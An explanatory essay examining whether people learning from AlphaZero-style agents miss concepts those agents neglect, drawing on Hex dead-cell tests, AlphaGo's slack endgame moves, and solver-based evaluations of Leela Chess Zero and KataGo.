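# Can people learn from a superhuman game agent the concepts it neglects?

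## What is the concern, and how does an agent like AlphaZero choose its moves?

AlphaZero is a method for teaching a computer to play board games, published by the company DeepMind in 2017. A program built this way starts with only the rules and learns by playing against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, reported superhuman play at chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go within 24 hours of training. People have since studied AlphaZero's games for ideas to borrow, and researchers have tried to extract ideas directly from its network. Such a program may well have a lot to teach, but the concern is about the concepts it neglects.

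Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, studied an AlphaZero-style agent that plays the board game Hex. They built positions to test whether the agent would play moves that could not affect the result, and it did so in about a quarter of them. They warned that some concepts may be "provable" and useful to people yet have little effect on how a remarkably strong agent plays, and that this will matter as people begin trying to learn concepts from machines.

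Some empty cells on a Hex board are dead, meaning they cannot change the winner, whoever fills them. "Provable" here means that, for certain small patterns of pieces, a player can prove a cell is dead from the pattern alone. So the agent was ignoring a fact about the game rather than departing from a human habit of doubtful worth.

The warning takes up two sentences of the paper, and no people took part in the study, so Lovering and colleagues had evidence about the agent and none about anyone learning from it. The concern is easier to test as three separate claims:

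- The agent neglects some concepts that people find useful.
- Its games, or the methods that read concepts out of its network, therefore convey those concepts badly.
- People who learn from the agent end up without those concepts, or with a wrong idea of how much they matter.

"Neglect" can mean that a concept has little influence on the agent's moves, that the network encodes it poorly, or both. If the network encodes a concept but the agent doesn't act on it, a method that examines the network might still recover the concept, while someone who only watches the games would miss it.

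An agent can neglect a concept without doing much harm to someone who studies its play. A Hex player who already knows about dead cells loses little by studying an agent that fills them. A beginner with no other teacher is worse off, because most of the agent's moves are strong, a few have no effect, and the board doesn't show which are which.

### Hex, Go and chess

Two players play Hex on a rhombus-shaped board of hexagonal cells. Each player owns one pair of opposite edges. They take turns placing a piece on any empty cell, and the first to join their two edges with an unbroken chain of their pieces wins. Pieces never move or leave the board. A draw is impossible. With perfect play the first player always wins, so people usually add a rule that lets the second player swap sides after the opening move. Jones, who trained the agent for *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), left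 out the swap rule to keep the program simple. Lovering and colleagues used a nine-by-nine board.

In Go, players place stones on a grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. In chess, a player wins by checkmate, an attack on the opposing king that the opponent cannot escape.

### How AlphaZero learns and moves

AlphaZero is built around a neural network that takes in a position and gives two outputs, a policy and a value. The policy is a probability for each legal move. The value is a single number between −1 and 1 that estimates who will win. For a Hex position with forty empty cells, the policy is forty probabilities that add up to one. A value of 0.9 means the player to move is very likely winning.

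Before each move, AlphaZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) to explore possible continuations from the current position, rather than simply playing the move its policy rates most probable. The policy guides which moves the search explores, and the value estimates how good the resulting positions are. The search returns more often to moves that turn out well. Each move's share of the visits becomes its new probability, and AlphaZero uses these probabilities to pick its move.

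The search usually improves on the raw policy, and training uses the difference to improve the network. The network starts with random settings. The program plays games against itself, with search choosing the moves for both sides. It stores each position with the probabilities that the search produced and the final result of the game. It then adjusts the network to bring the policy closer to the search probabilities and the value closer to the result. The adjusted network plays the next batch of games, and the cycle repeats. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, describes the same loop for AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that came just before AlphaZero.

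"Closer" has an exact meaning. Training lowers a quantity called the loss, which Silver and colleagues defined as

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

z is the result of the game for the player to move (+1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss), and v is the network's value estimate. If the network gave a position 0.9 and that player went on to win, the first term is (1 − 0.9)², or 0.01. If the player lost, it is (−1 − 0.9)², or 3.61, and training lowers the estimate sharply.

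In the middle term, p is the policy and π is the list of search probabilities. The expression πᵀ log p is the sum, over all legal moves, of each move's search probability times the logarithm of its policy probability. For example, if three legal moves have search probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and policy probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the term, with its minus sign, is about 0.83. It falls to its minimum of about 0.64 when the policy matches the search probabilities.

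The last term, c‖θ‖², depends on θ, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and not on how anyone plays. ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squares of these numbers, and c is a small constant that sets how heavily the term penalizes large ones. This penalty makes the network less likely to fit chance patterns in its training games.

The symbol z matters most to the concern because it records only who won. A win in thirty moves and a win in sixty both give +1, and every position along the way gets that same value. *Diversifying AI* (2023), which deals with AlphaZero in chess, describes the same setup in terms of rewards. The reward is zero at every step before the end of the game, and the discount factor is 1. A discount factor below 1 shrinks a reward for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.99, a win ten steps away would be worth about 0.90 now and a win thirty steps away about 0.74, whereas with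 a factor of 1 both are worth 1.

Nothing in the loss favours a short win over a long one, or in Go a wide margin over a narrow one. A slow or pointless move lowers the agent's expected result only if it puts the win at risk. This applies to the policy too, since it learns to copy the search, the search relies on the value, and the value learns from the game's result, z. Lovering and colleagues made the same observation about their Hex agent and contrasted it with MoHex, an older Hex program whose programmers included an instruction to complete a winning connection. AlphaZero's designers could also have scored games differently. Silver and colleagues described the method as optimising the expected outcome, allowing for draws "or potentially other outcomes".

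### Concepts, and how to test for them

Researchers define "concept" in different ways. For Lovering and colleagues, it is a useful pattern that applies across many board positions, and an agent understands a concept if it both recognises the pattern and uses it in play. Their simplest example is the bridge, in which two pieces of one colour can be joined through either of two empty cells between them. If the opponent takes one cell, the owner can take the other, so the pieces are effectively connected.

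*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) defines a concept more formally, as any function written by a person that turns a position into a number. One of the paper's concepts returns 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes a concept as a unit of knowledge, and requires that teaching it to another agent should help that agent with a task.

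These definitions differ in how something qualifies as a concept. Under the two from 2022, a person picks the concept and then asks how AlphaZero treats it, so a concept that AlphaZero neglects still qualifies. Under the third, an idea qualifies only if it helps with a task. If the task is to find AlphaZero's own moves, an idea that AlphaZero can do without may never qualify. For this question, a concept is a pattern or idea that applies across many positions and helps a player choose moves, whether or not any agent uses it.

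A probe tests whether the network encodes a concept. To probe for the pair of bishops, a researcher collects positions with and without the pair, runs each through the network, and records the internal activity at one layer. Without changing the network, the researcher then fits a linear formula that predicts from this activity whether the pair is present. If the formula predicts well on new positions, and better than one fitted to an untrained network, training has made the information easy to read at that layer. But a network can encode information without using it to choose moves, and McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds correlations and can't establish causes.

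That gap is the reason for behavioural tests, which are constructed positions where the agent's moves show whether it uses a concept. To test the bridge, Lovering and colleagues built boards where White intrudes on one of the bridge's two cells and Black must answer on the other or lose the game. The test for dead cells is less sharp, because an agent can fill one and still win. For this test, they let the agent play the game out against itself and counted it a failure if the agent ever filled the dead cell.

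Unlike either tool, a tablebase shows what the best move was in a chess ending. It is a database, worked out backwards from the final positions, that gives the exact result with best play for every position with few pieces left, such as any placement of a king and queen against a lone king. Many tablebases also give the number of moves to checkmate, so a researcher can separate a move that throws away the win from one that only delays it. In Hex, MoHex can do part of this job, since it plays perfectly on boards up to nine by nine.

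### What people know and machines do not

Most researchers who write about learning from machines start from a different gap, which Been Kim, who studies how to make sense of neural networks, described in a 2022 talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR. According to AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022), Kim said that the things people can represent only partly overlap with the things machines can represent. Kim's example of something only the machine could represent was move 37 from a game that AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, played against the champion Lee Sedol. Commentators found the move very strange, and it turned the game. In the abstract for the talk, ICLR's *Beyond interpretability*, Kim described the ultimate goal as a language "that will enable us to learn from and be inspired by AI".

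Schut and colleagues use M for what machines know and H for what people know. M∩H is the knowledge they share, M−H is what only machines know, and H−M is what only people know. They thought most research had stayed within M∩H, and they set out to find concepts in M−H and teach them to chess grandmasters. The concern about neglected concepts relates to H−M.

Later work has mostly followed the same direction. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, imagine a conversational version of AlphaZero that works out what a chess player already understands and sets puzzles to introduce a superhuman idea. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, discuss H−M explicitly and propose inventing new words to convey concepts both ways. For human concepts, though, they taught the machine,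 training new words so that a language model would follow what people mean by a response's length or diversity. That helps people control a model, but it does not address what happens to a person whose teacher lacks the concept.

An experiment on human learners shows how the concern could arise even when the teaching goes well. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, had people choose paths through a network in which each link won or lost points. The best strategy was to accept losses early to reach the richest links later. In all-human groups, one of 600 participants discovered it. A simple learning program found it within five minutes. The researchers put three such programs into the first generation of 15 other groups, and let people in each later generation choose whom to copy from the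 previous one. In nine of those groups, people continued to use the strategy in every later generation.

This is an encouraging result for M−H. But about 87 per cent of participants copied whoever had the highest score. In the groups that began with machines, every player in the last generation had learned through a chain that led back to a machine, and none of the original human players had a line of pupils that lasted that long. The task counted only points, so Brinkmann and colleagues had no reason to look for anything that was lost. If the first human players had known something useful that did not raise the score, it had little chance of being passed on, because participants chose their teachers this way.

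The concern extends beyond H−M because neglect comes in degrees. AlphaZero's network might encode a concept well enough for a probe to find it, which would put the concept in the shared part, yet still give it far less weight than people do. Schut and colleagues suggest that this may apply to material, the total worth of a player's pieces, which AlphaZero seems to emphasise less than human players do. Hewitt and colleagues expect that even concepts that look shared would differ on careful inspection. A learner could therefore pick up the right concept from the agent but misjudge when it matters.

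## Which concepts did an AlphaZero-style agent neglect in Hex?

Lovering and colleagues tested nine Hex concepts, and the agent fell short on two of them, dead cells and captured cells. Both are kinds of cell that a player should not fill. The agent filled them in about 25 per cent of the tests, and its network encoded these two concepts less well than the others. It is hard to tell how serious this is, because the study does not separate pointless moves in games the agent had already won, where they do no harm, from those in games that were still open, where they can lead to a loss.

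### The agent

Jones trained the agent for *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, a study of how playing strength depends on computing power and board size. The agent's network has eight layers of 512 neurons, and the agent searches only 64 positions before each move. It won 92 per cent of its games against MoHex when playing Black, who moves first.

That figure is slightly less impressive than it looks, because Black can always win Hex with perfect play when there is no swap rule. The agent is strong, but it started each of those games in a winning position and still made mistakes that lost it about 8 per cent of them.

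Lovering and colleagues repeated their tests on three smaller or differently shaped agents from the same project. Two of these, one with four layers and one with two, also won 92 per cent of their games as Black. The third won 77 per cent.

None of these networks started with information about which cells touch each other, although every concept in the study depends on it. The network received the board as a list of cells, and the agent learned the layout from the results of its own games. Lovering and colleagues compared the numbers that the network's first layer attached to each cell, and found that neighbouring cells came to have similar numbers during training. By the fifteenth of twenty saved versions of the network, the closest matches were nearly all true neighbours.

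### The nine concepts

Each concept is a template, a small pattern of pieces and empty cells with a known consequence. Lovering and colleagues took the templates from two guides, Matthew Seymour's *Hex: A Strategy Guide* and King's *Hall of Hexagons*. *A Beginner's Guide to Hex* (Silverman and Seymour, 2021) introduces basic tactics and templates before openings and strategy.

Seven of the nine are "positive" concepts, which help a player find a good move:

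- **The bridge, crescent, trapezoid and span** let a player join pieces in the middle of the board, whatever the opponent does. The bridge, with its two pieces and two empty cells, is the smallest.
- **The edge template** does the same for a single piece and a nearby edge. The study used two versions and counted them as one concept.
- **The bottleneck and the escape** concern ladders. In a ladder, one player keeps pushing towards an edge and the other has to block every push, so two rows of pieces grow side by side. In a bottleneck, the defender holds out to the end and wins. In an escape, the attacker already has a piece in the ladder's path and uses it to break through.

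The remaining two are "negative" concepts, the dead cell and the captured cell.

A cell in the middle of a Hex board has six neighbours. If four neighbours in a row are black and the other two are empty, the cell and its two empty neighbours form what Hex players call a useless triangle. The cell is dead, because it helps neither player. White could run a chain through it only by holding the other two corners of the triangle, but those corners touch each other, so the chain would already be connected without the cell. Black gains nothing from it either, because the black pieces around it already touch one another and both empty corners.

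Black captures two adjacent empty cells, A and B, if, for example, five black pieces form an arch over them so that each cell touches three of the pieces. If White plays A, Black plays B, which gives A four consecutive black neighbours and makes White's piece useless. If White plays B, Black plays A with the same result. Both cells are effectively black already, so neither player gains by filling them.

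Computing whether a cell is dead is generally difficult because the answer can depend on the whole board. Lovering and colleagues therefore used only templates where the answer is easy to work out. The cases the agent failed on were among the simplest.

### What the network encoded

For each concept, Lovering and colleagues generated about 2,500 boards, roughly 2,000 to train a probe and 500 to test it. They placed the template somewhere on an empty board and scattered enemy pieces around it. To make boards without the concept, they kept the same mix of pieces but moved the template's pieces to random cells, so a probe could not succeed just by counting pieces. They trained a separate probe on each layer of the network and reported the layer that gave the best result.

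A probe can still do well without drawing on the agent's knowledge of Hex, because some patterns are easy to detect in almost any description of the board. So the researchers also scrambled the boards, rearranging the cells in the same way each time, and trained new probes on the network's activity for these boards. A scrambled board carries the same information as the original, but neighbouring cells are no longer next to each other, so anything the network has learned about Hex should be of no use. A concept's selectivity is the accuracy on normal boards minus the accuracy on scrambled ones. If the probes were right on 90 per cent of normal boards and 65 per cent of scrambled boards, the concept's selectivity would be 25 percentage points.

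The network encoded the positive concepts well by this measure, though the two ladder concepts scored low. Probes could easily detect ladders even on scrambled boards, perhaps because ladders run along the edges and can appear in fewer places. A concept the network has learned can therefore have low selectivity because it is easy to detect.

Lovering and colleagues reported lower probing performance for dead and captured cells than for the other concepts, and singled out dead cells as the weaker of the two. They probed most positive concepts in a "short-term" form, where the template already connects to the board's edges and using it wins the game, but they probed dead and captured cells only in the "long-term" form, where the template stands alone. Scores for the long-term form were slightly lower across concepts, so the fair comparison is with the long-term bridge, crescent, trapezoid and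 span.

The probes' labels were also fairly coarse. They recorded whether each board contained the pattern, but not which cell was dead. A network could make the pattern easy to detect without representing that a particular cell is worthless, which is the fact that matters to a player.

### What the agent played

The researchers ran the behavioural tests for the positive concepts on 100 boards per concept, with three random seeds. To build each board, they placed the template and connected it to its owner's two edges. They then gave the opponent a chain that was complete except where it would have to cut through the template, and added a few random pieces to make the position legal. If the agent replies wrongly when the opponent plays into the template, the opponent completes the chain and wins.

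The agent began to improve on these tests about halfway through training, and by the end it could use all seven positive concepts to win. The search started choosing the right moves before the policy did, and the probes improved later still. This order suggests that the search found the concepts first and the network then learned them by copying the search. Even before the agent passed many tests, the right move's score had begun to stand out from the average.

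In the self-play tests for the negative concepts, the agent had to avoid filling a dead or captured cell for the whole game. It improved during training but still failed about 25 per cent of the tests at the end. The researchers ran the same tests on the other three agents and reached the same general conclusion, that AlphaZero does not fully use the negative concepts.

The 25 per cent is a share of games, not moves. If games lasted 40 moves on average and each failed game contained one move into a dead or captured cell, such moves would make up 25 of every 4,000, or one in 160. But the test counted only moves into cells in the template that the researchers had placed, not into the other dead cells that tend to appear as a board fills up. The study gives no figure for how many of the agent's moves were wasted overall.

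The 25 per cent figure also needs a baseline, because a player choosing cells at random would pass some of these tests by luck. If half the empty cells stayed empty until the game ended, a random player would leave any given cell alone about half the time. Lovering and colleagues plotted the pass rate from early in training, when the agent was weak, but did not calculate a rate for random play. The improvement over training suggests that the agent learned something about these cells, but it is hard to say how much without knowing how long the games lasted.

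### Two games that Black had already won

Lovering and colleagues described two endgames to show how the agent wastes moves. In the one they constructed by hand, Black can win immediately by playing cell B, or play cell A to form a bridge that guarantees a win on Black's next turn. MoHex, which has a built-in rule for completing a winning connection, plays B. The researchers ran the agent's search on this position 100 times, and in most runs it gave A a higher probability than B. The search valued B at 1 and A only slightly lower.

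The other endgame came from one of the agent's own games. Black has a chain of three bridges, one to the top edge, one in the middle and one to the bottom edge, and White cannot stop the connection. Black needs three more pieces, one in each bridge, and six cells make progress, two per bridge. But the agent sometimes played a seventh cell, G, that did almost nothing. Most of the available moves had values above 0.98, so the search had little basis for choosing between them. The agent played on from this position 100 times and took more moves than necessary in 49 of them.

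These examples show the behaviour clearly, but they aren't evidence of how common it is. The researchers built one position for the purpose and picked the other as an illustration, so the figure of 49 in 100 applies to a single position, not to the agent's endgames in general. In both positions, Black would have won whether or not it wasted a move.

### Why the tests forced the agent's hand

If Black has a bridge that would win the game but plays somewhere else, the agent may not have recognised the bridge, or it may treat the two moves as equally good because it can still win later. To distinguish these explanations, Lovering and colleagues built forced positions, where using the concept was the only way to win.

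The researchers also tested unforced positions, in which the opponent's chain was not connected and Black could safely play elsewhere. The agent's pass rates on the internal and edge templates were lower in these positions. The researchers attributed this to the agent taking a longer route to victory, and said it may still have seen the concept as winning. They also varied other features, such as which colour owned the template and whose turn it was, but only whether the opponent's chain was connected made a significant difference.

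I think this comparison matters more to the concern than the study suggests, because all the tests for dead and captured cells were unforced.

An agent that filled a dead cell failed the test even if it could still win, whereas any failure in the tests of the seven positive concepts lost the game. This difference partly explains why the agent succeeded with bridges but had a 25 per cent failure rate with dead and captured cells. The agent also did worse with bridges when a mistake would not lose the game.

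### Did the wasted moves ever cost a game?

An extra piece never hurts its owner in Hex, so filling a dead cell has the same effect as passing. What a pass costs depends on the position:

- If the player would still win after passing, it costs nothing.
- If the player is winning but has to act now, it costs the game.
- If the player is already losing, it costs nothing against a perfect opponent, though it gives up a chance for a weaker opponent to go wrong.

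If White plays in one of a pair of captured cells and Black answers in the other, each side has used one move and it is White's turn again, so White has lost nothing. The test still counts this exchange as a failure.

Lovering and colleagues did not report how many of the agent's failures fell into each group. Many may well have been harmless, because every test ran to the end of the game, and a game of Hex often has a clear winner well before the last move. After that point, neither side loses anything by filling a dead cell, and the agent had two chances to fill one because it played both sides. The researchers' usual method of building test boards also connected the template to the edges. If they used it for dead cells too, many of the games may have been nearly decided from the start.

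Some of the failures may still have been real mistakes. The agent lost games to MoHex from winning positions, and nobody has reported whether any of those losses involved a dead cell. The weaker probe results would also fit an agent that sometimes can't tell a dead cell from a live one. But Lovering and colleagues acknowledged that they had not shown that failing to recognise a concept on a given board leads to misusing it on that board. They leave both explanations open, describing the agent as sometimes "either blind or agnostic to a winning move".

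MoHex plays perfectly at this board size, so it should be possible to measure how often the wasted moves turned a winning position into a losing one. A researcher could take each position where the agent filled a dead cell and use MoHex to find out who was winning before and after the move. The code is public, and the original tests for negative concepts took about 35 minutes of computing for the main agent. Solving the extra positions would add to that time, especially for positions early in a game.

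If the agent fills dead cells only once a game is decided, a learner could avoid most of the bad examples by ignoring moves made after the value estimate gets close to 1 or −1. If the agent also fills them while the outcome is still undecided, that filter would not help, and the learner would copy moves that lose games.

### Other limits, and later work in Hex

On every board in the forced tests, the opponent was about to complete a winning chain. Lovering and colleagues pointed out that an agent could therefore pass by following the general rule "interrupt the opponent's chain", without having learned anything specific to bridges or trapezoids. They replied that the agent's scores differed somewhat between concepts, and that it would still have to use the concept to interrupt the chain. That is a fair reply, but the tests are clearer evidence that the agent can respond to urgent threats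 than that it can plan with these templates earlier in a game.

The boards were also synthetic, with random pieces added, and the agent might never reach such positions in its own games. An agent may play less sensibly in a position unlike any it trained on, which could affect the results for dead cells in particular. Lovering and colleagues noted, however, that positions from human games would be unfamiliar to AlphaZero too. Generating the boards with a program also let them control which concept was present.

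No known study has replicated the dead-cell tests in Hex. In *Experiments with Hex in OpenSpiel and AlphaZero*, Daliri (2022) also trained and evaluated AlphaZero players for Hex, using OpenSpiel, an open-source system for building game-playing software.

Stronger or more flexible Hex programs are now available to test. The agent in the 2022 study plays on one board size, without the swap rule. aji (2026), a hobbyist programmer who built a similarly restricted Hex program, contrasts it with "real" Hex bots such as KataHex, which can play on various board sizes with or without the swap rule. Running the dead-cell tests on KataHex would show whether the 25 per cent figure is typical of this kind of agent or comes from a weakness of one small network with a 64-position search.

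## Does the agent waste moves because it does not care or because it does not know?

The evidence points to both indifference and ignorance. Nothing in AlphaZero's training favours a quick win over a slow one, which can explain why such agents waste moves in games they go on to win. But researchers who compared similar agents with exact solutions in chess and Go also found positions where the agent had a win and gave it up, which indifference to speed can't explain.

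### Why a won position gives the search little to go on

Late in a won game, most moves still win, whether quickly or slowly, so the network learns to give nearly all the resulting positions a value close to 1.

Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, described the same problem in Go while building a program that aims for higher scores. They wrote the chance of winning as

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(α + x)))

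where α is the player's expected lead in points, β measures how reliable that estimate is, and x is any number of bonus points. Suppose β is 1 and there are no bonus points. A player who slips from half a point ahead to half a point behind sees the chance of winning fall from 62 to 38 per cent. A player who slips from ten points ahead to nine loses less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Morandin and colleagues compared this with the "vanishing gradient" problem in training neural networks, where the signal that should guide improvement becomes too small to use.

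When values are this close, the policy has more influence on which moves the search explores. At each step, the search gives every move a score and explores the one with the highest. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection*, describe the score as the sum of two parts, Q and U. Q is the average value of the positions explored so far after that move. U is a bonus that depends on the move's policy probability and on how often the search has already visited it. The standard formula for the score is

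Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

where P is the move's policy probability, n is the number of visits to that move, N is the number of visits to all moves, and c is a constant that sets the size of the bonus.

Suppose Black can win at once with move B, or play move A and win a turn later. B ends the game, so its Q is exactly 1.00. A also guarantees a win, but the network has to estimate the values of the positions that follow, and A's Q comes out at 0.98. The policy gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.2. For simplicity, assume that the search ignores all other moves, c is 1.25 and there are 64 visits in total.

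The search ends up visiting A 46 times and B 18 times. At that point the two scores are almost equal:

- A: 0.98 + 1.25 × 0.6 × 8 / 47 ≈ 1.108
- B: 1.00 + 1.25 × 0.2 × 8 / 19 ≈ 1.105

So A gets 72 per cent of the visits, although B has the higher value and wins immediately. This example illustrates the rule and does not reproduce the Hex agent's search. Changing A's value while keeping everything else the same shows what the search responds to:

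| Value of move A | Visits to A | Visits to B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (same as B) | 48 | 16 |
| 0.98 (slightly lower) | 46 | 18 |
| −1.00 (A loses) | 2 | 62 |

The search quickly stops visiting a losing move, but the small difference between 1.00 and 0.98 takes only two visits away from A. The search would have to run for about 2,500 visits before B had as many as A.

Training then adjusts the policy towards these visit counts. Its preference for A moves from 3 to 1 towards about 2.6 to 1, so the habit fades slowly. This weak pressure towards the quicker win exists only because the network slightly underestimated A. If the network correctly valued both moves at 1, the visits would follow the policy and the habit would persist.

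Haque and colleagues give a chess example where the policy is also wrong but the values are far apart. One queen move wins and another draws. The policy gave the drawing move a slightly higher probability, 0.107 to 0.097, but the network's value for the resulting position was 0.35 after the winning move and 0.01 after the drawing move. The search settled on the winning move after only a few simulations.

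The agent's indifference to wasted moves could also keep it from learning which moves are wasted. Lovering and colleagues suggested that the Hex agent may encode and use dead cells poorly because it has no "qualms" about wasting a move when the result stays the same. If filling a dead cell rarely changes who wins, learning to recognise dead cells would do little to improve the network's results. The network might then fail to recognise one in the rare position where a wasted move would lose.

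### AlphaGo's slack moves

Go players noticed this behaviour before anyone tested for it in Hex. In the second game of AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, commentators called its move 167 (of 211) "slack" because it seemed to give Lee a chance to recover. AlphaGo won, and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said the program had been confident of winning since about the middle of the game, when professional commentators still couldn't tell who was ahead. Lovering and colleagues think the move may have had the same cause as the wasted moves in Hex.

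Tanguy Chouard, who covered the match for *Nature*, also reported that AlphaGo sometimes gave up material because it maximised its chance of winning, whereas people tend to maximise territory. Andy Jackson of the American Go Association told Chouard that some of these odd-looking moves may have led Lee to underestimate the program early in the first game.

The following year AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin. Hassabis told reporters afterwards that the program always tries to maximise its probability of winning rather than the size of the win, according to VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017).

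Michael Redmond, a professional player who reviewed many of AlphaGo's games, was less comfortable with the habit. In AGA E-Journal's *Redmond's AlphaGo-AlphaGo commentaries launched* (2017), he praised the version called Master for simplifying complicated positions, but said it had a "disturbing habit of losing several points in the endgame" and winning by the minimum. He saw similar endings in the 50 AlphaGo self-play games that DeepMind published. The winning side might be ahead by 1.5 or 2.5 points with twenty moves left and finish ahead by half a point. He told AGA E-Journal that one of these games looked like a game between two people until it "gets weird in the endgame". He said this was because AlphaGo's goal is to win, and by that stage it was going to win whatever it did.

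That explanation fits the games where AlphaGo really was winning. In AGA E-Journal's *AlphaGo Zero-AlphaGo Master* (2017), Redmond said that Master, playing against the later version AlphaGo Zero, seemed to be "closing up shop" as if it had already won, and wondered whether it had misread a 60-move sequence. If it had, its relaxed play came from a mistaken estimate of who was ahead. A spectator could not have distinguished the two cases by the style of the moves.

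### Does giving up points make a win safer?

After the match with Lee, players on a Go forum argued about whether these endgame moves were mistakes. yamiyodare started the thread, *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame*, by complaining that AlphaGo can win but can't increase its winning margin. Another player asked why it should need to, since the margin doesn't count.

Some players thought that giving up points could make a win safer. One player, Kirby, pointed to the only game AlphaGo lost to Lee, where Lee's move 78 was so unusual that the program had given it about a one in 10,000 chance of being played. To avoid such surprises, a leader might reasonably give up a few points for a simpler position, as strong human players do. SmartGo's *Four more games* makes a similar suggestion about move 80 of the first game, which a professional had called slack. AlphaGo may have already calculated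 that it was winning and used the move to reduce risk in that part of the board.

The other side thought these moves only left less room for error. Spight, in the same thread, argued that a player who gives up points may later make a mistake bigger than the remaining lead. AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning might have accounted for this, but the estimate can be wrong. Spight also thought many of the moves looked silly rather than safe. Spight called one late move in the fifth game a misstep, though not a silly one, because it was worth 1 point when another was worth 1.25. It didn't lose the game and may not have lost even a point, but the same choice could lose a game if the rest of the board were different.

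A player called lightvector tried to reconcile the two sides:

- Go programs do sometimes give up points for nothing, without having worked out the rest of the game. Zen, another strong program, lost some games this way. It misjudged one part of the board, gave up points elsewhere because it thought it was far ahead, and ended up losing when the misjudged part turned against it.
- But giving up points never loses a game on its own. The program must also be wrong about whether it needs the points. Programmers could therefore prevent these losses by improving the program's judgement, and this did more for its strength than fixing the silly moves.

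I find lightvector's account convincing for programs, but less reassuring for people who learn from them. A person who copies a program's habit of giving up points does not also acquire its judgement about when it can safely do so. Robert Jasiek, another player in the thread, said that correct endgame play matters even more if AlphaGo is to serve as a model for people.

The two sides were also partly discussing different moves. A player who is ahead can sensibly make a concession that gains something in return, such as the removal of a threat. The endgame losses that Redmond described in the self-play games seem to have gained nothing.

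### Chess endings with a known answer

In most positions from real games, nobody knows the best move for certain, so it is hard to tell whether an odd move is a mistake. Tablebases solve this problem for chess endings. Haque and colleagues used one to test Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program based on AlphaZero.

The test covered all positions with three or four pieces, including kings, where the choice of move could affect the result. A move counted as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss, so a move that only delayed a win did not count.

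The researchers compared a strong network with one from early in training, both with and without search. Without search, the strong network made 47,581 mistakes in about 20.6 million four-piece positions, or roughly one in 430. With a search of 400 simulations per move, it made 714, or about one in 29,000. In three-piece endings, the search removed every mistake.

More search usually reduced the errors. With a queen against a rook, the strong network alone failed to hold 2 per cent of the drawn positions. The failure rate fell to 0.03 per cent with 400 simulations and to about 0.001 per cent with 1,600. Many of the network's errors therefore come from gaps in its knowledge that the full program can make up for, but concepts extracted from the network alone would still have those gaps.

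Some errors took much longer to correct. In one position, two king moves win and a third only draws. The network valued the drawing move at 0.91 and the better of the winning moves at 0.85, and the program needed about 12,000 simulations to switch to a winning move. In another position, the network's policy favoured the winning pawn move, but the search chose a drawing king move until it reached about 2,700 simulations.

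The first of these looks a lot like indifference. The program gave high values to several moves and played one that it rated as nearly winning. Without the tablebase, an observer could easily have concluded that all three moves won and that the program chose among them arbitrarily.

Haque also ran a harder test with Husna and others in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, which Müller presented in a 2024 talk. They sampled positions with a king, queen and rook against a king and queen. Draws were much harder for the program to hold than wins, and more search again improved its play considerably.

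These tests count any winning move as correct, so they don't show how often Leela wastes moves. Haque and colleagues left that question for future work, along with the effect of the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. A program that keeps choosing slower wins could therefore end up with a draw, even if no single move looks like a serious mistake.

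In more complicated chess positions, Leela can fail to find the right move even with a very large search. *Chess AI* (2021), a study of competing types of chess program, tested it on a composed puzzle where the side to move is far behind in material but can force checkmate. After searching 60 million positions, Leela still had not found the checkmate. It had spent 92.5 per cent of its search on one wrong move and 7.4 per cent on the right one. The policy had initially given these moves probabilities of 15.8 and 7.4 per cent. The winning line includes a sacrifice that makes sense only once the program has searched the whole sequence, so the values did little to shift the search away from the move the policy favoured.

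*Impartial Games* (2022) reports that Leela also had difficulty identifying the winning move in chess positions where that move depends on parity, meaning whether some quantity is odd or even.

### Go endings decided by half a point

Go has no equivalent of a tablebase, because the board fills up instead of emptying. But some endgames split into separate areas, which a program can solve one at a time before combining the results. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) used an exact solver of this kind to test KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program based on AlphaZero.

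Their hardest positions were 22 puzzles from *Mathematical Go*, a 1994 book by Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. White moves first in each puzzle and wins by half a point with perfect play. White can't give up a point and still win, so the puzzles are a good test of whether a program can find the right move. KataGo also takes points into account when it evaluates a position. In *Go Lives*, Lantz contrasts this with earlier programs that evaluated only the chance of winning.

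KataGo's strong network picked a winning move in 58 per cent of the original puzzles on its own, and in 74 per cent with a search of 100 visits. With the same search, it picked a winning move in 98 per cent of 126 positions taken from perfectly played continuations of the puzzles. Many of those positions were easier because either they had several winning moves or there was less left to play for.

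More search did not reliably help. As Husna and Müller increased the search limit from 100 visits to 102,400, the strong network's success rate rose at first and then fell. In one puzzle, only one move wins, and KataGo never found it, even with more than 200,000 visits. According to Müller's talk, KataGo put White's chance of winning at around 30 to 34 per cent, when the true figure was 100. In another puzzle, a small search found a winning move and a longer search replaced it with a losing one. KataGo gave the winning and losing moves similarly high ratings throughout.

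Husna and Müller then had KataGo play against the solver from 120 winning positions. KataGo won 109 games and lost 11. The solver won all 120 when it had the winning side.

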